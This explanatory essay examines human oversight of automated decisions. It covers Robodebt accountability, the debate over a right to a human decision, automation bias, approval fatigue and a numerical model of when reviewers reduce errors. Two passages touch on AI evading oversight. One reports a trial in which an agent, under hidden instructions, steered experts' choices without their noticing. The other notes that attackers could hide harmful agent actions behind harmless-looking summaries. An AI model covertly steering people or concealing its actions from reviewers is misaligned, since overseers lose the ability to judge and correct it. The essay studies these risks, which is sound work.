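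It took longer to decide who was to blame, and few people were held responsible. Inquiries overseen by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including former agency heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who were still in the public service faced sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. The NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had misled another department in 2015, while the Robodebt scheme was being prepared for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The NACC lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either official to prosecutors. It made no finding of corruption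 against the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

These findings were against people who had designed, approved or defended the scheme, so the people blamed were roughly those who had control, as Matthias's condition requires. But establishing who had known what took a royal commission, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Having an employee sign every debt notice would have identified someone much sooner, but that person would not have chosen the method or been able to change it.

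### Holding the organisation liable

An alternative is to make the organisation liable for wrongful decisions whether or not a person signed them. The organisation chooses the system, sets the cut-off, decides how many minutes a reviewer gets and keeps any savings. It can usually afford to pay, too. The Robodebt refunds came three years before the royal commission reported. The class action included a claim for unjust enrichment, which alleged that the government was holding money it had no right to keep. Such a claim does not require proof of which official was at fault.

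Aviation offers a model that still allows individual blame. Wagner cites a 2014 European Union regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, although gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. He also reports that courts increasingly focus on whether the organisation's procedures were adequate. In lending, the same approach would protect a loan officer who missed an error in the two minutes the bank allowed her, but not a manager who hid test results.

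Organisational liability also has weaknesses. The organisation pays, in this case with taxpayers' money, so the officials who caused the harm may lose nothing. A company may decide that compensation costs less than better decisions. If it bought the system, it and the supplier may dispute which of them is liable, an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a maker of hiring software. Individual fault can still affect what victims receive. SBS notes that the 2021 Robodebt settlement did not account for information the royal commission later uncovered; the new settlement was more than four times as large.

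Neither compensating people nor assigning blame requires a person on each case. A signature can put the blame on the wrong person, as when an insurer's doctors sign refusals in bulk. Explaining a decision requires good records and someone who can interpret them when the affected person asks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended plain-language descriptions of how automated decisions work, access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit the systems, all of which are possible without an employee approving every decision.

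The need to correct errors is the strongest reason to have a person review each case. The Robodebt commission recommended a clear path to review, but it also had no doubt that some people paid debts they did not owe because they were not practically or psychologically able to prove otherwise. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The government had removed the officers who asked employers for missing facts before anyone received a debt. Where people are unlikely to appeal, someone needs to check the facts before an adverse decision takes effect, and needs the authority to stop it.

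## Is something lost when no person makes the moral judgment?

According to the moral capacity argument, there would be a reason to keep a person in the decision even if the machine made no mistakes. Suppose a hospital's AI system refuses a patient an expensive treatment that might extend her life. The system has read her whole file and is not biased, and a panel of good doctors would have refused too. She has no error to complain about, but on this view she is still wronged because no person has considered her case and concluded that she should go without the treatment.

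A weaker version of the argument is that AI systems make worse moral judgments than people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) criticises the book *Noise* for treating bail as little more than a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. This leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants, and there may be no single best way to balance these factors. But AI systems may get better at weighing them, so Tasioulas also argues that the procedure matters, not only the outcome. Accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine. But he thinks a robot judge handing down prison sentences would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if its sentences were less biased.

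### Recognition respect and moral weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops the argument as it applies to decisions made within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's (1977) idea of recognition respect, which is the respect we owe people simply because they are human moral agents. People don't have to earn it, as they do admiration, so a convicted murderer has as much claim to it as the judge.

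Bearing the moral weight of a decision about a particular person requires someone to adopt the judgment as their own, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. A doctor does this by studying the case, deciding that the system is right and telling the patient so, but not by just reading out the system's conclusion. It also involves feeling. Susienka believes that we should feel something when we make a life-changing decision about someone else, even when it is the right one.

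Susienka argues that recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of a decision when a person's liberty or life is at stake, and that an AI system cannot. She accepts that some systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotions and any share in human vulnerability. In her view, the patient or defendant therefore gets a decision without recognition, and a correct decision does not make up for that. Giving all defendants the same AI judge would treat them equally, but none of them would be recognised. Even if a future system could bear moral weight, Susienka would still ask whether people should pass their duties to something that does not have the same obligations to others.

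She also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode. This part of her argument is less convincing because people also generalise from earlier cases, which weakens the appeal to individual justice as well.

A sceptic might ask how a lack of recognition can wrong a patient if it doesn't change her treatment. People do seem to care about recognition in other settings. If a widow learned that software had written and sent the condolence letters from her late husband's colleagues, she would probably feel that she had lost something, even if the words were the same. But a condolence letter exists to express an attitude, while a credit decision is mainly meant to be correct. The argument is therefore strongest where a decision also expresses how a community regards the person, as a prison sentence does.

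### What the decision-maker loses

Susienka argues that people who hand over such decisions also diminish themselves. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies start to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who sentences people has to face what the law does to them, and this keeps open the question of whether the law is right. The juries that refused to convict when murder carried an automatic death sentence had faced that question, whereas a system built to apply the law correctly would have convicted.

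Josiah Ober and Tasioulas add a practical worry in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Aristotle and AI White Paper* (2024). If people stop judging real cases, they may lose the skill, and then they will be less able to tell whether AI judges are any good.

Most of this is prediction. Susienka gives no measurements of how delegation affects people's sense of responsibility, and the effect presumably depends on how much they delegate. A doctor who leaves one kind of refusal to software still has many other hard decisions to make.

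### Judges who could stand trial

On another account, AI judges lack a human judge's position rather than some quality of mind. A human judge lives under the law she applies and could herself become a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. They connect it with self-rule, in which people submit to judgment by others who are subject to the same judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury. They count role-reversibility among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they do not claim that juries arose because of it. By their test, courts will be ready for robot jurors once robots are also tried as defendants.

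This argument depends on how realistic it is that decision-makers could one day face the same kind of decision themselves, not on whether a machine is conscious or how well it judges. A loan officer may well apply for a loan, but many of the officials who allocate emergency shelter will never need it.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could tell a system to shorten the sentences of defendants who had abusive childhoods, but Ober and Tasioulas explain that those sentences could not express the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", as a human judge's mercy can. Their claim is about what the shorter sentence means, and a defendant may care more about its length.

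Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, strict limits on what an AI judge can impose might also achieve this. Supporters of role-reversibility would have to show that it matters for its own sake.

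### A right to a human decision

Ober and Tasioulas propose a new human right to a human decision, which people may have if a machine's decision deprives them of something they are entitled to. Where the right applies, either AI systems may not make the decision at all, or the person can opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards. Their examples include hiring, prison sentences, loans, welfare benefits, university admission and priority for medical treatment.

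They give three grounds, using courts as their main example. The first is explanation. A litigant wants the reasons that actually led to the decision, not a story constructed later. The AI system Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top patent lawyers, but it uses facts such as the names of the judge and the parties, which are not reasons for anyone to win. According to the Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), many judges share this concern and think that judging means reasoning towards a conclusion, not back from one. The second ground is accountability. The people who install an AI judge answer for that choice, but only a human judge can answer for having considered this litigant's case. The third is solidarity, since judge and litigant share a human condition that gives them some understanding of each other.

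One reply to the first of these is that human judges do not always reveal, or even know, what moved them. Better technology might also produce systems that report their real reasons. But Ober and Tasioulas think it would not supply solidarity, because even a conscious, rational machine would remain an outsider to human life. They do not consider their case conclusive. They leave the list of protected decisions to public debate, accept that it may vary between cultures, and are open to AI judges in some cases.

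Some form of the right is already law in many places. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces it to a French law of 1978 and finds versions in China, several US states, an African Union treaty and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The laws differ on whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal, and on how involved a person must be in the decision. Shany nevertheless thinks the right is well on its way to becoming a universal human right.

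European human rights law may come to include it too. In *Keynote Speech*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, suggested considering whether and how to amend the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people as AI develops. *AI in the Courtroom* instead interprets the Convention's existing right to a fair trial in the light of human dignity, which requires no amendment. On that reading, the right strongly favours keeping human judges at the centre of the process.

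### Arguments against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for the right. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. People might have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons. The state might owe each person reasoned and individual consideration. Automated decisions might harm society more widely. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right, so he is a critic of the right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate. He would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court to deal with unfair procedure, invasions of privacy and discrimination. He also argues that, because people are involved in every machine decision at some stage, the dispute is about when they take part.

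One of Huq's examples shows how insisting on human judgment can harm people. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the task had a far lower success rate. Pipes are not owed recognition respect, so residents were left with a less accurate method without any moral gain.

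Huq's conclusion leaves room for a narrower right, and Susienka claims only that the right exists in at least some high-stakes cases. Her argument also differs from his four justifications, because she thinks the patient lacks someone who bears the weight of the decision. Hearing the patient and giving reasons for the decision might not provide such a person.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) goes further than Huq. He examines the purposes behind the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop. At a bank, people might debate the lending criteria in advance, hear challenges from refused applicants and supervise the system as a whole. A supporter of Susienka could accept his verdict on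 the existing right and still believe that patients and defendants deserve something the law has failed to deliver.

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case gets through 1,440 cases in an eight-hour day. At that pace she cannot know what each decision means for the person concerned, so she bears no moral weight in Susienka's sense. Susienka also doubts that the power to override is enough. She expects reviewers to use it rarely and thinks that such arrangements put more distance between the decision-maker and the person affected. If recognition is what matters, a hurried reviewer's signature may be worse than an openly automated decision, because it leads the patient to believe that somebody considered her case.

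Decisions people make without machines can also fail this standard. The overburdened officials in Lipsky's account worked by routine and gave each client little recognition. Replacing such an official with software may therefore deprive the client of little recognition.

### Less harm or more moral agency

Suppose doctors deciding on treatment for 1,000 patients would wrongly refuse 30 of them, and an AI system would wrongly refuse only 10. If the system decides instead, 20 fewer patients go without treatment they should have had, but the doctors stop acting as moral agents in these cases.

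A traditional answer to why God allows evil is that a world where people are free is better than a harmless world where they are not. Anyone who wants people to keep making moral decisions that a machine would make better needs a similar claim, that human moral agency is worth the harm people do when they exercise it. That claim is hard to defend to the 20 patients whose health would suffer so that doctors could exercise their agency.

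However, the choice need not be the same everywhere. Legal systems already keep people from deciding their own disputes, because they would judge them badly, and most of us consider that progress. A society might accept automated decisions where they save hundreds of lives and reject them where the only gain is profit. It might also keep a doctor in charge and have the system explain its advice to her, although her involvement takes time, and in urgent cases delay can be fatal.

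Susienka accepts that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall. In that case, she says, we should be honest about the loss and try to limit it. So on her view the loss should be weighed against other considerations, and it does not justify a ban in every high-stakes case. She would also let people have an AI judge if they want one, as someone who has experienced a pattern of biased treatment might.

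### What people say they want

Most of the evidence on preferences is about courts and fairness. According to Hietsch's *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that the public at first considers human judges procedurally fairer than algorithms, and Lee and colleagues (2019) found that people accept algorithmic decisions as fair when the algorithm is transparent and they have some control over the outcome. That control resembles a chance to appeal, so people may want a human judge partly because they want to be able to get a decision changed. To isolate a wish for recognition, an experiment would have to offer people a human and a machine with the same accuracy, outcome and right of appeal.

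The Flint case suggests that people do not always accept a more accurate tool, although residents may not have believed that it was more accurate. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. This is weak evidence about AI, because virtual care still involves a human doctor.

People's preferences also depend on which humans they have in mind. In a 2021 poll, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of their parliaments with AI. Tasioulas links the result to disillusionment with democracy, and Susienka suspects that mistrust and social division contributed. These polls and experiments all date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a language model, and attitudes may have changed since.

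### Which decisions the argument covers

Susienka expects the protected decisions to be those about our liberty, health and relationships. Ober and Tasioulas give a longer list that includes decisions about jobs and loans, but their arguments about mercy and solidarity apply less well to these. The case for a human decision is strongest when the person affected has a lot at stake, the decision-maker already has duties to her, and the question is about values as well as facts.

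Refusing a patient treatment that might extend her life meets all these conditions, whereas reading her scan is mainly a question of fact. Setting a credit card limit meets hardly any of them. The stakes are usually modest, a bank does not have a doctor's duty of care, and the main question is whether the customer will repay. Other decisions fall in between. An employer owes more to a worker it dismisses after 20 years than to one of 10,000 applicants it has never met. Refusing a mortgage is serious for the applicant but rests largely on a prediction. Repossessing a family's home over missed payments also raises questions of hardship and mercy.

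For the decisions it covers, the argument requires a person to approve the decision before it takes effect, not just have the power to override it, and to have enough time to understand the case and the authority to decide otherwise. She can use an AI system's analysis as long as she reaches a judgment she is prepared to call her own. She should also tell the person affected herself and listen to the reply. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

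An appeal to a human would satisfy the right that Ober and Tasioulas propose, but it provides recognition only to people who appeal, and many of Robodebt's victims never did. Having a person review every refusal is feasible only when there are few of them. A hospital that refuses 20 treatments a week could have a doctor spend an hour on each. A card company that sets 20,000 credit limits a week would need 500 full-time reviewers to spend an hour on each.

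## Why do reviewers accept wrong advice from AI?

Even reviewers with enough time and training follow wrong advice from AI. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot on a scan. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked but that she would have found on her own.

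The idea that people rely too much on automated advice comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. In an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students flew a simulated plane, some with a computer that prompted them to act. When the computer failed to flag an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed wrong prompts, even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both kinds of error affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

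Early studies of doctors gave similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes another study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a detection tool. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but errors of omission would explain the result. If readers treat an unmarked area as clear, they can miss cancers they would have found unaided, and the most skilled readers would have found more of these.

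### How a wrong recommendation gets through

Suppose a loan officer opens a file and sees "refuse" at the top. The recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to move too little. She looks for reasons to refuse, and most files contain some. Expertise may hide this effect without removing it. In an experiment that The Transmitter recounts, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as students, but while the students admitted this, the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

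Time pressure seems to make reviewers anchor more strongly on the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but experts also abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice, at a rate of 7%. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's and the harm from wrong advice appeared to be greater.

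Checking also takes effort. Suppose the bank's system is wrong in 3 files out of 100 and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Even a loan officer who catches every mistake will spend about 11 hours checking for each one she finds. Accepting a recommendation takes her a second and is right 97% of the time, and when it is wrong, the applicant bears the consequences.

Lack of effort is probably not the whole explanation, because rewarding people for being right only partly solves the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI,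 yet their confidence nearly doubled. When accuracy was rewarded and mistakes were penalized, they followed the advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The experiments measure the harm wrong advice does but can't show how often AI gives it in ordinary use.

Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. A loan officer who checks 30 files and finds no errors learns, correctly, that most checks find nothing, so she reads the next file faster. The share of errors she catches can fall for months before anyone notices, because a missed error looks like a correct recommendation until the applicant complains.

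Agreeing with the system is also safer for the reviewer. If she follows wrong advice, she can say that she relied on the tool her employer gave her, but if she overrides the system and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, and there is a record of the advice she ignored. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against AI advice are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept advice she doubts, even if she has the time and skill to check it.

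### Less practice for harder moments

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation in industrial control rooms can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires a current understanding of the process, which people gain by controlling it and tend to lose when they only watch. A good system usually fails in unusual conditions, so the operator has to take over when the job is hardest.

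The same could happen to a loan officer who has spent five years confirming a program's recommendations. She has assessed few files from scratch, so when the program misreads an unusual one, she may no longer see the mistake. Researchers have since reported signs of this loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Bainbridge's argument implies that a person makes a poor backup unless she keeps practising. It does not prove that automation makes results worse overall, because a system that seldom fails may prevent more mistakes than the lost skill causes.

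### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working. Each of 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Before starting, they read that the system was 96% accurate in validation tests. The researchers set the AI's recommendations to be correct for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

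Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call the second procedure cognitive forcing, and the team expected it to make the recommendation less influential and help people catch mistakes.

In the first block, participants gave the right answer 81% of the time, less often than the AI alone would have. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and participants rejected the advice and gave the right answer 58% of the time. Half the recordings were normal and half abnormal, so tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time.

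Judging before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first finished with 52% right answers, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. They changed correct first answers to agree with a machine that was wrong every time. Neither harder recordings nor the mismatched pictures can explain the drop in their final accuracy, because their first answers had not become significantly worse over the four blocks.

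Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard the 96% figure mistakenly doubted themselves instead of the system when they disagreed with it.

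The trial has limits. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Each group had only 24 people, so the evidence that judging first made things worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a doctor can normally examine the patient. But a slower decline would probably be harder to notice, especially on a busy ward.

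### Deferring when neither answer is wrong

Reviewers also defer on questions that have more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. The company summarises the trial in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), and the researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describe it in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty analysts used a Claude agent to study data from a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend whether it should expand or end an advice programme.

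The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two defensible options and, unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When analysts had already picked an option and the agent then disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

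The coin flips had no statistically significant direct effect on the final recommendation, but they seem to have had a large indirect effect. In an exploratory analysis, the four flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor reading those justifications would have seen little sign of the agent's influence.

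None of this was automation bias in the strict sense, because neither option was wrong. Following the agent may even have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, against 6% of those done with it. The agent also had hidden instructions to argue for one side, unlike most systems. But KIberblick notes that without such instructions the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations used it, their experts might all lean the same way while each believed the choice was their own.

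### Approval fatigue

AI agents ask for permission, often many times in one task. A clerk who uses one to process loan files might have to approve every email it sends and every record it changes. Most requests are harmless, but each one stops the work until she answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but no longer pay close attention to them.

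An agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. People also seem to check polished results less. According to The Decoder's article on Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, Anthropic analysed almost 10,000 conversations with Claude and found that users checked facts slightly less often, by 3.7 percentage points, when the output was a finished product such as a document or small app.

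According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build AI agents, have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

Approval fatigue might also make future systems harder to review. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that reveal problems, and the next reviewer will have even less to question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply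 that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This makes the task harder to learn, but people may still be able to learn it.

### Rejecting right advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. But Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often give advice more weight if they believe it comes from an algorithm. A fixed attitude to machines does not seem to explain both results.

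The source of the advice may matter less than its content. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study in which internal medicine doctors adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI system or a human specialist had written them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) similarly found, in three experiments in the Netherlands, that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

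Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in one experiment, for both human and algorithmic advice, but not when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suspect that the officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits.

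Selective use of advice can add bias to a system's output. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also influenced them unequally, pushing their predictions up for Black defendants and down for white ones. The participants were not judges, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. But they could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and a reviewer needs to know both to override well.

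### What decides which error appears

Reviewers accept wrong advice partly because it fits their first impression. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who dismiss correct AI suggestions that contradict their initial view and accept wrong ones that fit it. Participants in the heart-sound trial, by contrast, gave up correct first answers. Confidence may explain the difference. A doctor who is sure of her diagnosis will tend to reject advice that contradicts it, while an unsure doctor who has heard that the system is 96% accurate will tend to defer to it. In Aubreville's experiment, the pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their own ability relied less on the AI.

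The same people can reject right advice and accept wrong advice within an hour. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right about nine recordings out of ten and participants were right about roughly eight, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the right recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong ones. By the last block, they were accepting 42% of the wrong recommendations.

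Greater scepticism reduces errors only if reviewers can tell which decisions to doubt. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a sceptical reviewer overrides one in five without being able to tell which are wrong. She corrects 20 mistakes but makes 180 new ones, which leaves 260 errors. If she had accepted every decision, there would have been 100.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) traces both errors to this lack of knowledge, a mismatch between a person's trust in the system and its reliability on the case at hand. In a controlled study with 272 participants, people made better decisions when they were shown how the system had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident and wrong. Telling them the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Participants in the heart-sound trial had only the overall accuracy figure.

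## When does a human reviewer reduce errors?

A reviewer reduces errors if she corrects more wrong decisions than she spoils right ones. Whether she does so depends on the AI system's error rate (e), her catch rate (d) and her false override rate (f). The system gets a share e of its decisions wrong and the rest, 1 − e, right, so review reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Imagine a bank with 10,000 loan files, whose loan officers correct 40% of the software's wrong recommendations and overturn 2% of its right ones. They are 20 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the software gets 5% of the files wrong, it makes 500 errors. The officers fix 200 of them but make 190 new ones among the 9,500 files it got right, so reviewing all 10,000 files reduces the total by only ten, to 490. If the bank then buys software that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same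 officers fix 80 of its 200 errors but add 196, which raises the total to 316.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

These officers reduce errors only when the software's error rate is above f ÷ (d + f), or about 4.8%. Below that rate, they add errors. Equivalently, d ÷ f must exceed (1 − e) ÷ e. This required ratio rises as the software gets more accurate. A reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one if the software is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is wrong 1% of the time.

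### Suspicion is not skill

Telling the officers to be more sceptical would raise both their catch rate and their false override rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, analyses checking with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell errors from correct work (sensitivity) separately from how readily they call something an error. Sensitivity is the catch rate minus the false override rate, after each is converted into a position on a bell curve. The loan officers' 40% catch rate becomes −0.25 and their 2% false override rate becomes −2.05, so their sensitivity is 1.80.

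If their sensitivity stays the same but they become suspicious enough to catch 60% of errors, they will overturn about 6% of right recommendations. At an error rate of 5%, they fix 300 errors and make about 580, leaving about 780. If they instead override only when they are very sure, they might catch 20% of errors and overturn 0.4% of right recommendations. They then fix 100 errors and make about 40, leaving about 440. The more hesitant officers do better, although they miss four errors out of five. A bank that praises officers for the errors they catch, without counting the ones they make, will encourage them to override too often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the same warning about tests that score only the errors a person finds.

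### Reviewing only the doubtful files

The bank can also have its officers review only the files the software is least certain about. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the 1,000 least certain files contain 300 of its 500 errors, officers who review only those files fix 120 errors and make 14 new ones among the 700 correct recommendations. That leaves 394 errors, compared with 490 when they review everything, with a tenth of the work.

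Selective review works here because it raises the error rate in the files the officers see to 30%, far above their break-even point. The other 9,000 files contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.2%. If the officers reviewed those too, they would fix 80 errors but introduce 176 new ones.

The gain depends on how well the software's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. If officers instead reviewed 1,000 files chosen at random, those files would contain about 50 errors, and the officers would fix 20 of them but make 19 new ones. Selective review also leaves 200 errors that no officer will see, and the affected applicants' only recourse is to appeal.

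### When mistakes have different costs

So far every error has counted the same, but wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one do different kinds of harm to different people. With unequal costs, review is worthwhile if

e × d × (cost of a mistake she fixes) − (1 − e) × f × (cost of a mistake she makes) > cost of reviewing one file

Suppose a bank's officers review only refusals, and 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. At the same rates as before, the officers turn 40 wrong refusals into loans and 18 right refusals into bad loans. If a wrong refusal costs the bank $500 in lost profit and a bad loan costs it $5,000, the officers save the bank $20,000 but lose it $90,000, before counting their pay. But a wrong refusal also harms the applicant. If we value that harm at $4,000, the officers save the bank and applicants $180,000 in total. After subtracting the $90,000 lost on bad loans and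 $15 for each review, society is $75,000 better off.

The same review therefore costs the bank more than it saves, even though it is beneficial overall. A bank that considers only its own finances would drop it, which is one reason a law might require review that companies would not choose.

### What the condition assumes

The condition assumes that each case has a right answer. That is roughly true when the question is whether a borrower will repay, but much less true when it is which homeless family should get a flat first. Where people reasonably disagree about the answer, there is no agreed count of errors to reduce.

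It also treats d and f as fixed, but reviewers' behaviour changes. They may check less carefully as errors become rarer, so the officers in the example might catch fewer than 40% of the better software's mistakes. They might also overturn fewer of its correct recommendations as they come to trust it, which would make the 2% row of the table too pessimistic.

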